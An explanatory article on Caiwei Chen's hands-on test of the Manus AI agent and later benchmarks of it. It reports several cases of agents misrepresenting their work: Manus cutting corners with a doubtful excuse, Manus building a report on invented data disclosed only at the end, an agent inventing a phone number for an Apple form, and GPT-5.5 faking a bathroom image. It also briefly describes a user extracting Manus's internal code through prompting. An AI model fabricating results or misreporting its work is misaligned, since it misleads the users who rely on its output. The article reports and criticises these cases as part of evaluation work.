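# Caiwei Chen's hands-on test of the Chinese AI agent Manus

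## What Manus was and what was claimed for it in March 2025

On 11 March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published "Everyone in AI is talking about Manus. We put it to the test.", in which the reporter Caiwei Chen tested Manus, a new AI agent from the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect. Chen asked it to list notable journalists who cover technology in China, find two-bedroom homes in New York City, and nominate candidates for the magazine's annual list of innovators under 35.

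Chen gave Manus a favourable verdict, with reservations, when it had been public for less than a week. Few of the people discussing it had used it, and almost everything published about how well it worked came from its developer, Butterfly Effect.

### Agents, base models and Deep Research

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers in the chat, an agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a web page or running a small program, and the software performs it and feeds the result back. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished. The user gets a finished spreadsheet or report instead of advice on how to make one. But an early mistake, such as misreading a web page, can affect every later step.

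A general-purpose agent is an agent sold for many kinds of everyday and office tasks, rather than for a single trade such as programming. Every agent is built on a large language model, called its base model. A company can sell an agent built on a base model it did not make, as Butterfly Effect did with Manus.

Butterfly Effect and Chen both measured Manus against Deep Research, OpenAI's month-old web-research agent in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained by trial and error on hard browsing tasks, and it worked on a question for 5 to 30 minutes before delivering a report with citations. OpenAI warned that it could still invent facts and often failed to convey how uncertain its findings were. Deep Research read sources and wrote reports, while a separate OpenAI agent, Operator, took actions on websites. Part of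 Manus's appeal was that it offered both kinds of work in one product.

### How Manus worked at launch

In the launch video, Butterfly Effect mentioned only "several distinct models". Within days, an X user called Jian asked Manus for the code running in its own working environment and received it. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), Jian found signs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a set of 29 tools, and Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a web browser. Ji Yichao (also known as Peak Ji), the co-founder and chief scientist, then broadly confirmed these findings. Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which the team had fine-tuned, or trained further for particular jobs. The team was already testing the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

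Manus divided its work among several agents, and the user dealt only with the executor. heise online's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search* also describes a planner, which analysed the task and laid out the steps, and a knowledge component, which supplied relevant information and good practice. Ji said the work was split because of context length. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and a long task piles up web pages, notes and error messages, so it helps if each agent receives only what its own part requires. Ji added that people who tricked the executor into revealing its instructions mostly got made-up answers, because it had no access to what the other agents knew.

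*From Mind to Machine* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025), an academic overview that draws largely on secondary sources, describes a third agent that verifies the executor's results before Manus delivers them. Ji, who helped build the system, mentioned "other components" but did not name a verifier, so it seems safer not to assume that Manus had a separate checking stage.

Manus worked on a remote machine running the Ubuntu operating system, isolated from the user's own computer. It could browse the web, write and run short Python programs, and save files. Yong Qian, a company founder who tried it early, told Fortune that Manus drew up a task list, worked through it step by step, fixed problems as they arose and asked questions when it needed new commands. Users could choose between a standard mode and a slower, high-effort one.

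A window called Manus's Computer showed users what the agent was doing on the remote machine and let them take over at any point. Chen singled this window out as the feature that set Manus apart from Deep Research and similar tools. It also lets a tester see which pages the agent opened, which gives them some chance of working out why an answer went wrong.

### The company behind it

Many early reports called the developer Monica, after the product Butterfly Effect already offered. ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025) traces the company's history. Xiao Hong, the founder and chief executive, had built two assistants for managing accounts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, and a larger firm bought the second. In 2022 he started Monica, a browser extension he first conceived as "ChatGPT for Google". It came to offer all the major language models in one place. Ji, who had left high school at 17 to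 develop a mobile browser, joined late that year. The investors included ZhenFund, Tencent and Sequoia Capital China. In early 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered $30 million for the company. Xiao refused, and a funding round at the end of the year valued the company at nearly $100 million.

Two of Xiao's decisions shaped Manus. He aimed at consumers abroad because he thought they were a larger and commercially easier market than consumers in China. He also chose not to train large models because he believed a company without sufficient scale shouldn't. When Manus appeared, critics called it a "wrapper", a thin layer around other companies' models. Xiao had answered that objection about Monica in 2023, when he told investors that "if you can perfect the shell, that's still a big deal". The criticism has some force as a point about who did the hardest research, but it has little bearing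 on whether the product works for users. A company that uses someone else's base model can also switch to a better one when it comes out, as the Manus team was preparing to do. The business has lasted. TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) reported new funding as recently as October 2026.

### The claims

Butterfly Effect released a preview of Manus and a four-minute video on 5 March 2025, though several accounts date the launch to the next day. In the video, quoted in Global Times' *'Another DeepSeek moment'?* (2025), Ji called Manus "the first general AI agent" and "truly autonomous", and suggested it might be a glimpse of artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the launch page, Manus (2025), the company described the agent as "getting everything done while you rest".

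The team demonstrated Manus on office chores. *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research* (Liu, 2025) describes how they gave it a compressed file of ten résumés and got back an Excel spreadsheet that ranked and assessed the candidates. Manus also compared three stocks and compiled a list of properties in safe New York neighbourhoods with good schools. Chen's second assignment was similar to the property search.

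Calling Manus the "first" general agent was a stretch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all shown agents that could operate a browser, and Shen and colleagues report in their comparison that each could fill in forms and make purchases, Anthropic's through a programming interface. The claim is true only if "general" means something those products lacked, and Butterfly Effect did not define the term. It is also unclear what "truly autonomous" means for a product that sometimes stopped to ask questions and had a window that let users take over.

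The only numerical claim concerned GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but tedious, and that call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each has one short answer that a program can check. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than about five steps. One asks how many patients were enrolled in a certain acne trial, according to a US government website. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 questions have no limit on steps or tools. In one example, the assistant must identify an astronaut in a NASA photograph, find the group in which that astronaut trained, and work out which member spent the least time in space, to the minute. In 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with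 plug-in tools answered 15% correctly.

Manus published a chart in which it beat Deep Research and the previous record at every level. The table gives those figures as percentages, plus a second set of Deep Research scores that OpenAI published alongside the first.

| GAIA level | Manus, one attempt | Deep Research, one attempt | Deep Research, 64 attempts pooled | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
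| 1 | 86.5 | 74.3 | 78.7 | 67.9 |
| 2 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| 3 | 57.7 | 47.6 | 58.0 | 42.3 |

Butterfly Effect produced the Manus scores itself. According to its footnotes, it ran the agent in standard mode, configured as in the public product, and copied the rival figures from OpenAI's announcement. The comparison was fair in that it matched single attempts with single attempts, and Manus led by a wide margin at Levels 1 and 3 and by one percentage point at Level 2. But the company claimed a new state of the art at all three levels, which holds only if one leaves out the pooled results, in which Deep Research was ahead at Level 2 and slightly ahead at Level 3. The Decoder noticed that the chart's axis began at 30% instead of zero, which made the lead look bigger, and thought the scores were hard to verify because the company disclosed so little about its technology.

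OpenAI had found answers to the GAIA benchmark "widely leaked online" and blocked several websites so that its agent could not look them up. Butterfly Effect described no such precaution. That omission is not evidence that Manus copied answers, but an agent with unrestricted web access might come across them without anyone intending it, and outsiders could not tell whether Manus had.

Even a clean GAIA score would not have shown how well Manus could rank job candidates or shortlist flats, the tasks in the video. Such tasks may have several acceptable answers, and their quality is a matter of judgement, whereas GAIA questions have short factual answers. Mialon and colleagues also deliberately left out actions such as posting a comment or booking a meeting. GAIA now does little to distinguish the best systems, since by April 2026 the highest score on Steel.dev's leaderboard was 92.36%, about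 the human rate. The leaderboard lists Manus at 86.5%, marked as self-reported, among scores averaged over all levels, although that was its result on the easiest level alone.

### The rush for invite codes

The video had more than 370,000 views on X within about 20 hours. Chen reported praise from Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, and from Victor Mustar, head of product at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Manus's server on the chat service Discord had 138,000 members within days of the launch and more than 186,000 by the time Chen's article appeared.

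People called Manus "the second DeepSeek". Cheng (2025), in *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek*, recorded a version of the phrase on 6 March. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, had unsettled Silicon Valley that January with R1, a model that competed with American ones and, the company said, had been developed for a fraction of their cost. Manus resembled DeepSeek mainly in being Chinese and in surprising people. DeepSeek had trained its own model and released it for others to use and study. Fortune pointed out that Butterfly Effect published no detailed paper, code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so researchers could examine only the product.

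Manus required an invite code, and Chen wrote that under 1% of the people on the waiting list had received one. Global Times reported that CCTV.com, the website of China's state broadcaster, had found codes listed on a second-hand marketplace for 999 to 50,000 yuan ($137 to $6,900). Jing, a reporter in Shanghai, reported a top price of 100,000 yuan ($13,900) and noted that the company denied selling codes through any official channel. These were asking prices, and ChinaTalk doubted that anyone had paid the highest of them.

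*Manus Takes AI World by Storm* (Chang Chen, 2025) reports that some people suspected the company of rationing access to feed the excitement, and that Zhang Tao, the third co-founder, blamed a shortage of server capacity. The Decoder also quotes Zhang as saying that the current version was "still in its infancy". The team's infrastructure had been meant only for demonstrations. The two explanations are compatible, since a firm with a few dozen staff could well have run out of servers and also enjoyed the publicity.

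Limited access distorted what the public could learn about Manus. The company had given early access to selected YouTubers and influencers on X, and its website showed replays of tasks it had chosen. People on the waiting list could watch successes but could not try their own tasks to see where Manus failed. Some of the press repeated the company's figures. Jing, for example, reported the claimed GAIA record as fact.

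A reporter with a working invite code could choose tasks that the company had not selected, and publish the failures along with the successes. Two of the three assignments, the list of journalists covering Chinese technology and the nominations for the magazine's own list, were also in Chen's line of work. Chen was therefore better placed than a casual user to spot a missing name or a weak candidate without an answer key.

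## The three assignments and Chen's verdict

Chen alone wrote the MIT Technology Review article, in the first person. For each assignment, Chen gave Manus a request, reviewed the result and asked for changes, roughly as an editor would with a junior colleague. Readers learned the most from these rounds of revision.

### Reporters who cover Chinese technology

Chen first asked for a list of notable reporters covering technology in China. Manus returned five names and five honourable mentions, but gave examples of work for only some of them. When Chen asked why, the agent replied that this was partly due to lack of time, as it had tried to speed up the research. Chen found this funny and called it laziness. After Chen insisted on consistency and thoroughness, Manus produced a list of 30 journalists, including Chen, with each one's current outlet and notable work.

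The agent's excuse deserves some caution, because a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text that may have little to do with the actual cause. Chen mentions no deadline, and the model may have stopped once it had something that looked like an answer. Manus was capable of more than the short list, since the same agent with the same tools did far better after being told to try harder.

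Some of the employers Manus listed were out of date. It corrected them quickly when Chen asked it to look again, though a user who didn't know the field would have had no reason to ask.

The agent also had trouble reading the journalists' work. Many articles were behind paywalls, and it kept running into captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Chen could take over in the "Manus's Computer" window and solve them, but many news sites still blocked the agent for suspicious activity. Chen wanted a future version to ask for help when it hit such a barrier. The job took a little over an hour, and Chen could download the result as a Word or Excel file.

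### Two-bedroom homes in New York

For the property search, Chen set a budget and asked for a spacious kitchen, some kind of outdoor space, access to downtown Manhattan, and a major train station within a seven-minute walk. Manus took "outdoor space" to mean a private terrace or balcony and excluded every home without one. After some clarification, it produced a broader list, sorted into tiers such as best overall, best value and luxury. Chen thought it read like Wirecutter, the product-recommendation site. The search took less than half an hour, including the conversation. Chen suggested that it went faster than the first assignment because property listings are more open and better structured than news articles.

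A mistake like the one about outdoor space is easy to miss because the user sees a plausible list of homes but not the ones the agent discarded. A human assistant might have asked what Chen meant before starting. Agents were still poor at asking such questions more than a year later. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional work on desktop computers, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 had their lowest success rates on tasks with underspecified goals, where they needed to ask for the missing information. They tended to commit to a first guess instead. Both did best when the user gave concrete corrections. Manus likewise guessed wrong at the start of Chen's property search, and the mistake was fairly easy to correct.

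### Fifty nominees for Innovators Under 35

For the last and much larger assignment, Chen asked Manus to nominate 50 people for that year's Innovators Under 35, a list for which the magazine typically receives hundreds of nominations. Manus broke the work into studying past lists to learn the selection criteria, devising a search strategy, collecting names, and making sure they came from all over the world. It did not spell out its search strategy, but in the Manus's Computer window Chen could see it scrolling through the websites of prestigious research universities, announcements of technology awards, and news stories. Paywalls again limited its access, this time to academic papers as well as the press.

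Manus asked several times whether Chen could narrow the search. After three hours it had full profiles of three candidates. Chen pressed for all 50, and the agent eventually supplied them, but a few institutions and fields took up far too much of the list, which Chen read as a sign of incomplete research. Chen then asked for five candidates from China. Manus found five solid ones, though mostly favourites of the Chinese media. Chen gave up when the system warned that performance might decline if the conversation got much longer.

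The pages that Manus visited probably explain some of the skew. University websites, prize announcements and news coverage favour people who already have some recognition, so an agent that starts there will tend to find the same people as everyone else. A famous candidate can still be a strong one, though. The magazine's own 2025 list included Manus's chief scientist, whose profile, Innovators Under 35's *Yichao “Peak” Ji* (2025), opens with the viral launch video. The profile also contrasts Manus with agents that "require constant supervision". In Chen's test, Manus could work alone for long stretches, but Chen had to ask for changes to the first result in all three assignments.

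The warning about too much text points to a problem with correcting Manus, because each round of feedback adds to the text the model must process, on top of the web pages the agent has read. Feedback had rescued the first two assignments, but the third needed many more corrections, and the model had less room left to take them in.

### Small jobs on the open web

Chen concluded that Manus was best suited to analytical tasks that need extensive research on the open internet but have a limited scope, about what a skilled human intern could do in a day. The three results fit this conclusion. Manus did best on the property search, a small task that used open listings, and worst on the nominations, a larger task that needed some information that wasn't openly available. The list of reporters fell in between.

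Because task size and access to information varied together, the test can't show which mattered more. Later benchmarks suggest that agents struggle with large tasks even when the information is accessible. *WideSearch* (2025) has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that require an agent to gather many individually simple facts and organise them. The best system got 5% of the tasks entirely right, and most scored close to zero. People who had enough time and checked one another's work could get nearly all of them right.

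*WideSearch* uses a much harsher standard than Chen's. A table fails if any part of it is wrong, so a list of 30 reporters with one outdated employer would fail, although an editor might still find it useful. Chen's first assignment also had no single correct answer, since people can disagree about who is notable. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that agents struggle to produce complete lists than that their lists are useless.

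Manus might not have finished the nominations even if Chen had let it search for longer. In *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark of the same type with 228 tasks, the two systems that searched most, Qwen3.6 and Solar-Open-2-preview, used 66 and 57 tool calls per table and finished at or near the bottom. The top two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used 33 and 26. The main difficulty was putting a table together and checking it, and even GPT-5.5 got fewer than a fifth of the tables completely right. Newer models have come out since, but all of these systems were already much more recent than the ones inside Manus in March 2025.

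### The overall assessment

Chen compared using Manus to working with a "highly intelligent and efficient intern". Manus sometimes misunderstood requests, made wrong assumptions or cut corners, but it explained its reasoning clearly and improved substantially when given detailed instructions or feedback. Chen found it highly intuitive, suitable for people with or without a coding background, and "promising but not perfect". It gave better results than Deep Research on two of the three assignments, though it took significantly longer.

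Chen reported that Manus also crashed often and had a higher failure rate than Deep Research, a problem Ji said the team was working on. A few times, Chen tried to start a task and got a message that the service was overloaded. Occasionally the "Manus's Computer" window froze on one page for a long time. Chen thought Manus could become a preferred choice for individual users, particularly white-collar professionals, independent developers and small teams, if the company strengthened its servers.

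Chen weighed these faults against Manus's low cost. The Chinese outlet 36Kr had reported that Manus cost about $2 per task, one-tenth of the cost of Deep Research, which implies about $20 for a Deep Research task. The $2 was Butterfly Effect's own cost, not a price. Juro Osawa reported in The Information's *Salesforce and Manus Show the High Cost of Agents* that the company paid Anthropic an average of $2 per task, according to two people with direct knowledge, and was not yet charging users. The comparison holds only if the $20 is also what a task cost OpenAI to run, and Chen doesn't explain where that figure came from. The $2 is also an average across tasks whose costs vary a lot, and a three-hour search for nominees very likely cost more than a half-hour search for flats.

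Osawa's report also complicates Chen's advice about servers. The company was short of server capacity, but Osawa thought operating costs limited the number of users more, and that the company kept those costs down by requiring invitations. More servers would have reduced the overload messages, but the company would still have had to pay Anthropic for each task. Because the product had no revenue, each new user added to its losses.

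### Watching the agent work

Chen especially valued how transparent and collaborative the process felt. Manus asked questions along the way and stored key instructions as "knowledge" for later tasks. Users could step in at any point and could replay or share a finished session.

The window let Chen get past some of the captchas and showed which kinds of sources the agent was using for the nominations. Someone who received only the final list of 50 would have seen that it was lopsided but would not have known where to start fixing it.

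Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) have since made a similar case in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They argue that a pass or fail alone can make an agent look better or worse than it is, because shortcuts and flaws in the test can distort the score. For example, in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. Apple approved the app, so the agent met the main criterion, but the logs showed that it had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms instead of asking for a real one.

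An agent that can be interrupted may still be hard to redirect. In *DeskCraft*, both models did worse when the user changed something mid-task than when the user gave specific corrections, apparently because they had trouble repairing a disrupted plan. Most of the changes Chen describes came after Manus had delivered a result, which is the easier case.

### How much three tasks can show

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a test in which an agent gets a few long, messy tasks in real settings, people may help it past obstacles, and evaluators read the results closely instead of relying on a single score. Chen's test was similar but small and informal, with tasks that took hours instead of days. The main weakness of both is that they can't reliably rank agents, because when each task runs only once or a few times, one agent's results may differ more between attempts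 than they differ from another agent's.

The comparison with Deep Research is the weakest part of the article. Chen alone judged three tasks, without a scoring rubric. She did not publish Deep Research's answers or say which assignment Manus lost. The nominations assignment seems most likely, though that is a guess. It is also unclear whether Deep Research got the same follow-up instructions as Manus. If it didn't, Chen was comparing Manus's revised work with Deep Research's first attempt. She doesn't say whether Manus ran in its standard or its high-effort mode, so the mode might account for some of the extra time. She also gives no count of attempts or failures to support the higher failure rate.

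Chen was right to hold the pages blocked by captchas against Manus, because the test was a product review. A customer whose agent can't open half the news sites has a worse product, whatever the model could do with access. Kapoor and colleagues treat captchas as incidental obstacles that a person may clear as long as the write-up records it, which makes sense for finding out what a model can do.

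The test's findings on how Manus responded to correction are better supported. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how an open-source research agent responded to feedback, running it with three models on 50 research tasks and using detailed rubrics written by experts. Asking the agent to review its own report, with no hint about what was wrong, made almost no difference. One round of guidance about gaps in the research raised scores by about 8 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. A second round added 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 1 for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-4.1 lost 5. The agent rewrote the whole report each time, and in the worst case it lost almost a quarter of what it had previously got right.

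In that light, the jump in Chen's test from five reporters to 30 after a firm instruction looks ordinary. But the first round of guidance improved coverage much more than accuracy. The agents went on to satisfy around 60% of the breadth and depth criteria they had first failed, and only around 30% of the factual ones. Manus could save its work in files, so it may have been less prone to losing good material between drafts. Still, its longer list wasn't necessarily more accurate, and Chen doesn't report checking all 30 entries.

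## How the verdict compares with other tests

Other people who tried Manus in the spring of 2025 had reactions ranging from delight to exasperation. Much of the difference came from the tasks they gave it.

### Sandwiches, flights and reports

Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch had the worst experience with Manus. A few days after the launch, Wiggers told it to order a fried chicken sandwich for delivery from a well-rated fast-food restaurant. Manus crashed after about ten minutes. On the second attempt it found a suitable sandwich but couldn't place the order. When Wiggers asked for a flight from New York to Japan, it returned links to airlines and fare-search sites, some of them broken. It also failed to reserve a restaurant table and stopped with an error half an hour into building a fighting game. Axios's *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* (2025) cited Wiggers's disappointment as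 a reason to wonder whether Manus could live up to its claims.

In a story carried by Fortune, Bloomberg found users divided. Derya Unutmaz, a cancer immunotherapy researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, praised Manus's "great quality outcomes" but, like Caiwei Chen, found it slower than Deep Research. Ashutosh Shrivastava, a software developer in Bangalore, used it to build a website and a game, and said he had tried hundreds of AI tools and seen nothing like it. Others complained of slow service, crashes and factual mistakes. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called Manus "a half-finished product" and suspected the startup had rushed it out to attract investors.

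Two more accounts come closer to Chen's. Dean Ball, who could try only a couple of prompts, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *why manus matters* that it was the best general-purpose agent for operating a computer he had used, though glitchy and unpredictable. The tester in United Nations University's *Beyond Chatbots* waited almost a month for access, then asked for a critical analysis of Meta's newly released model, Llama 4. Manus delivered a detailed report in about fifteen minutes, but without citations. It added them when the tester complained, and made them working links after a second complaint. The report still leaned towards criticism of Meta, and it repeated claims from Reddit posts by supposed insiders without noting that they were unconfirmed.

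Three of Wiggers's four requests were transactions, while all of Chen's called for a document. An obstacle is much more likely to ruin a transaction than a document. A list of journalists may still be useful if one news site blocks the agent, but the agent can't order a sandwich if the restaurant's checkout page blocks it.

The choice of task can't fully explain the different results, since Shrivastava and Wiggers both asked Manus for a game, and she got a working one while he got an error message. The games may have differed in difficulty, but Manus was also short of computing capacity that week, so similar requests could easily have produced different results. With only one or two attempts per task, no tester could tell whether a failure came from an overloaded server or from the agent's limited ability.

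Another part of the disagreement comes from the kinds of problems testers ran into, since a user's feedback can improve a lazy first draft but can't prevent a crash or get the agent through a checkout it can't complete. Had Chen judged Manus on its first, short list of reporters, the article would have read more like a complaint. The United Nations University tester also got a better report by sending the first one back. When Wiggers retried the sandwich order, Manus got further but still didn't finish.

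### Invented data and the visible process

Manus failed in a more worrying way in Business Insider's test. It produced a polished report on public sentiment using invented data, and disclosed this only at the end.

After a crash, the user at least knows that something has gone wrong, but a report with tidy charts looks reliable. Someone who copied its main findings into a presentation without reading to the last page would have passed on made-up findings. The late disclosure is better than none, but the agent should have put the warning at the top or, better still, asked the user before going ahead without real data.

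The episode limits the conclusions that can be drawn from Chen's praise for transparency. A user could have noticed in the Manus's Computer window that the agent never opened a source for its figures, but only by sitting through the session or replaying it later and looking for a missing step, which is harder than spotting a captcha. Chen watched closely because that was part of the assignment. The United Nations University tester went to get a coffee, which is how the company meant people to use the product.

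So the window is most useful to someone who already suspects a problem and wants to find its cause. It is much less useful to someone who trusts the result, even though invented data would hurt that person most.

### How others repeated the verdict

Live Science cited Chen's article, and DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), a Stanford guide to how Chinese developers and officials talk about agents, very probably refers to it too. The guide opens with the launch of Manus and mentions "a journalist's comparison" in which Manus gave better results than "ChatGPT DeepResearch", despite problems with speed and stability. It doesn't name the journalist in its text, but the finding and the unusual spelling of the OpenAI product both match Chen's article.

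DigiChina's sentence in the Stanford guide keeps the caveats about speed and stability, but it reports only that Manus "provided better results", without mentioning that this rested on three tasks and one judge. Such omissions are normal when a finding is compressed into half a sentence, but as a result the ranking against Deep Research spread further than Chen's better-supported observations about feedback.

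### The Remote Labor Index

Larger tests followed, all using later versions of Manus than the preview Chen used. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the most demanding one, a benchmark of paid freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes its 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. Each project has a written brief, the input files, and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large jobs raised the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

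An agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work. Three human evaluators then independently compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The majority decides whether the project passes. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

Manus came first among six agents in October 2025, completing six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each (2.1%), while GPT-5 got 1.7%, ChatGPT agent (OpenAI's successor to Operator, with Deep Research's abilities added) got 1.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.8%. The six projects Manus completed were worth less than average, totaling $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value.

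Manus's lead of one project could be luck, but a second measure gives better evidence that it was ahead. Evaluators looked at two agents' attempts side by side and chose the one closer to acceptable. This measure covers all the projects, including those that every agent failed. Mazeika and colleagues turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players, and fixed the human professionals' score at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Grok 4, in second place, scored 468, so evaluators would be expected to prefer Manus's work about 56% of the time. This is a real but modest advantage, and both agents scored far below the professionals.

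The failures were often basic. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had several faults. One agent made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other cases, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next.

The few successes included sound effects, logos, report writing and collecting data from the web. Scale AI said agents succeeded at making some things from scratch but failed at complex editing, tool use and precise specifications with many steps. Chen's three assignments were all web research that ended in a written list, which was the kind of work agents already did best. They were still fair tests, since much office work is like this, but Chen's good results gave little reason to expect that Manus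 could, for example, draw a floor plan.

Later scores show how quickly other systems passed Manus. The table combines the July 2026 leaderboard from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* with a November score from Anthropic's published comparisons, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
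|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 and Manus 1.5 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

Hinchcliffe also gives about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Manus, meanwhile, had improved by just one project over three numbered versions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Manus, because the later systems had more resources. At launch, agents had a budget of at most $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the evaluators gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 $50 and Fable 5 $150, along with up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where the job needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that checks the files against the brief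 as a demanding client would, and sends them back until it approves the work or the money runs out. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from these changes, and nobody has published a run of Manus under the same conditions.

The critic automates the kind of feedback Chen gave Manus by hand. The Center for AI Safety found it especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. This fits Sabharwal and colleagues' earlier finding that an agent gains almost nothing from rereading its own report without guidance. The index had no critic at launch and leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, so Manus earned its 2.5% without feedback like Chen's. Feedback would probably have raised the score, but a few comments seem unlikely to have turned most of those deliverables into work a client would pay for.

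### Everyday tasks

Manus looks much better in a benchmark of ordinary errands and office work. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) has 104 tasks, about 60% of them from work and the rest from study and daily life. Slightly more than half give the agent an explicit procedure to follow, such as checking a conference's venue and dates on its official site before proposing a cheap and a fast way to get there from New York. In a quarter, the agent must work out unstated rules from an attachment, for example to find the cheapest way to buy a new iPhone from a document listing trade-in values and carrier plans. In the remaining fifth, it must revise existing work, such as rearranging an event's floor plan to meet a list of constraints. This last group is the closest to what Chen did with Manus, although the instructions are written in advance and aren't adjusted to the agent's mistakes.

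Manus 1.5 came first with 0.645, against 0.626 for ChatGPT agent. The difference is about two tasks out of 104, so it is safer to treat them as tied. The benchmark's summary also puts both kinds of product in the same top tier.

The benchmark also involves a conflict of interest. It comes from xbench, a testing project that the venture capital firm HongShan started. HongShan, formerly Sequoia Capital China, invested in Butterfly Effect, whose agent Manus ranked first by a narrow margin. The tasks and code are public, so others can check the result, and the Remote Labor Index, whose makers had no such stake, also ranked Manus above ChatGPT agent. The ranking is plausible, but a gap of 0.019 is too small to be strong evidence.

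The scores of 0.645 and 2.5% are compatible because the two tests grade work differently. *AgentIF-OneDay* breaks its tasks into 767 checks. For each task, the agent gains points for the requirements it meets and loses points for serious errors. The total, which can't fall below zero, is divided by the maximum, and the final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that earns seven points out of ten and loses one for a mistake gets 0.6 for that task. Under the Remote Labor Index's rule, work that was 60% right would almost certainly count as a failure. Manus could score 0.645 with flaws in nearly all the tasks, so the score doesn't mean that it finished 64.5% of them.

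The judges differ too. *AgentIF-OneDay* uses a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which agreed with human scorers on about 80% of the checks. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its own human evaluators with an AI judge and found that it ranked the systems in roughly the right order but scored new ones far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human evaluators. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the accompanying 3D model to see that the picture didn't come from it. Business Insider's sentiment report also looked good but lacked substance. The checks in *AgentIF-OneDay* are narrower and easier to verify than a verdict on a whole project, so its scores may well be less inflated.

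The tests also differ in the work they set. Planning a trip or comparing phone contracts mostly means reading, calculating and writing, which language models do well. Many freelance commissions need an agent to operate specialised software and then check the result by eye or ear for mistakes. A product can be the best available at the first kind of work and still be close to useless at the second. This is possible even if it leads on both, as Manus did in 2025, because ranking first only means doing better than the rivals.

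These results support Chen's advice about the kind of task to give Manus, which was analytical work with information from the open web. The evidence is more mixed for her other condition, that the job should be about what a skilled intern could do in a day. Half of the freelance projects took a professional longer than 11.5 hours, so many of them were too big by that standard, and Manus did fail nearly all of them. But when the Center for AI Safety sorted the projects by how long they had taken people, the success rates of the models it examined, if anything, rose slightly as the jobs got longer. The models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, while current models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

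However, those success rates come from very different kinds of work. Within a single kind, larger tasks can still go worse, as seems to have happened with Chen's third assignment. Someone deciding what to give an agent like Manus would do better to ask first whether the job consists of reading and writing, and then how many hours a person would need for it.

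## Chen's account of Chinese agent products and what happened next

Chen ended her Manus review by arguing that the agent was further evidence that Chinese AI companies were doing more than following Western ones, though she wasn't sure the comparison with DeepSeek was right. She said the Chinese companies were not only improving base models but also shaping how people adopt AI agents in their own way.

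Her test directly supports part of this, that a Chinese startup had designed a good product. It offers weaker support for the idea that the product was original, and it was too early to tell whether Manus would influence what others built and used.

### Product design on an American model

Manus ran mainly on Claude, which makes it an odd example of Chinese leadership in AI. Fortune raised this problem in the week of the launch, when it was unclear how much of Butterfly Effect's product was simply built on Claude and Qwen.

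The ability to read a web page and choose a sensible next step comes largely from the base model, so Anthropic deserves much of the credit for it. Chen's test could not separate Anthropic's contribution from Manus's, because Deep Research differed from Manus in both its model and its software. A cleaner test would run the same model inside Manus and a rival product. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to this, and there Manus completed only one more project than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without Manus.

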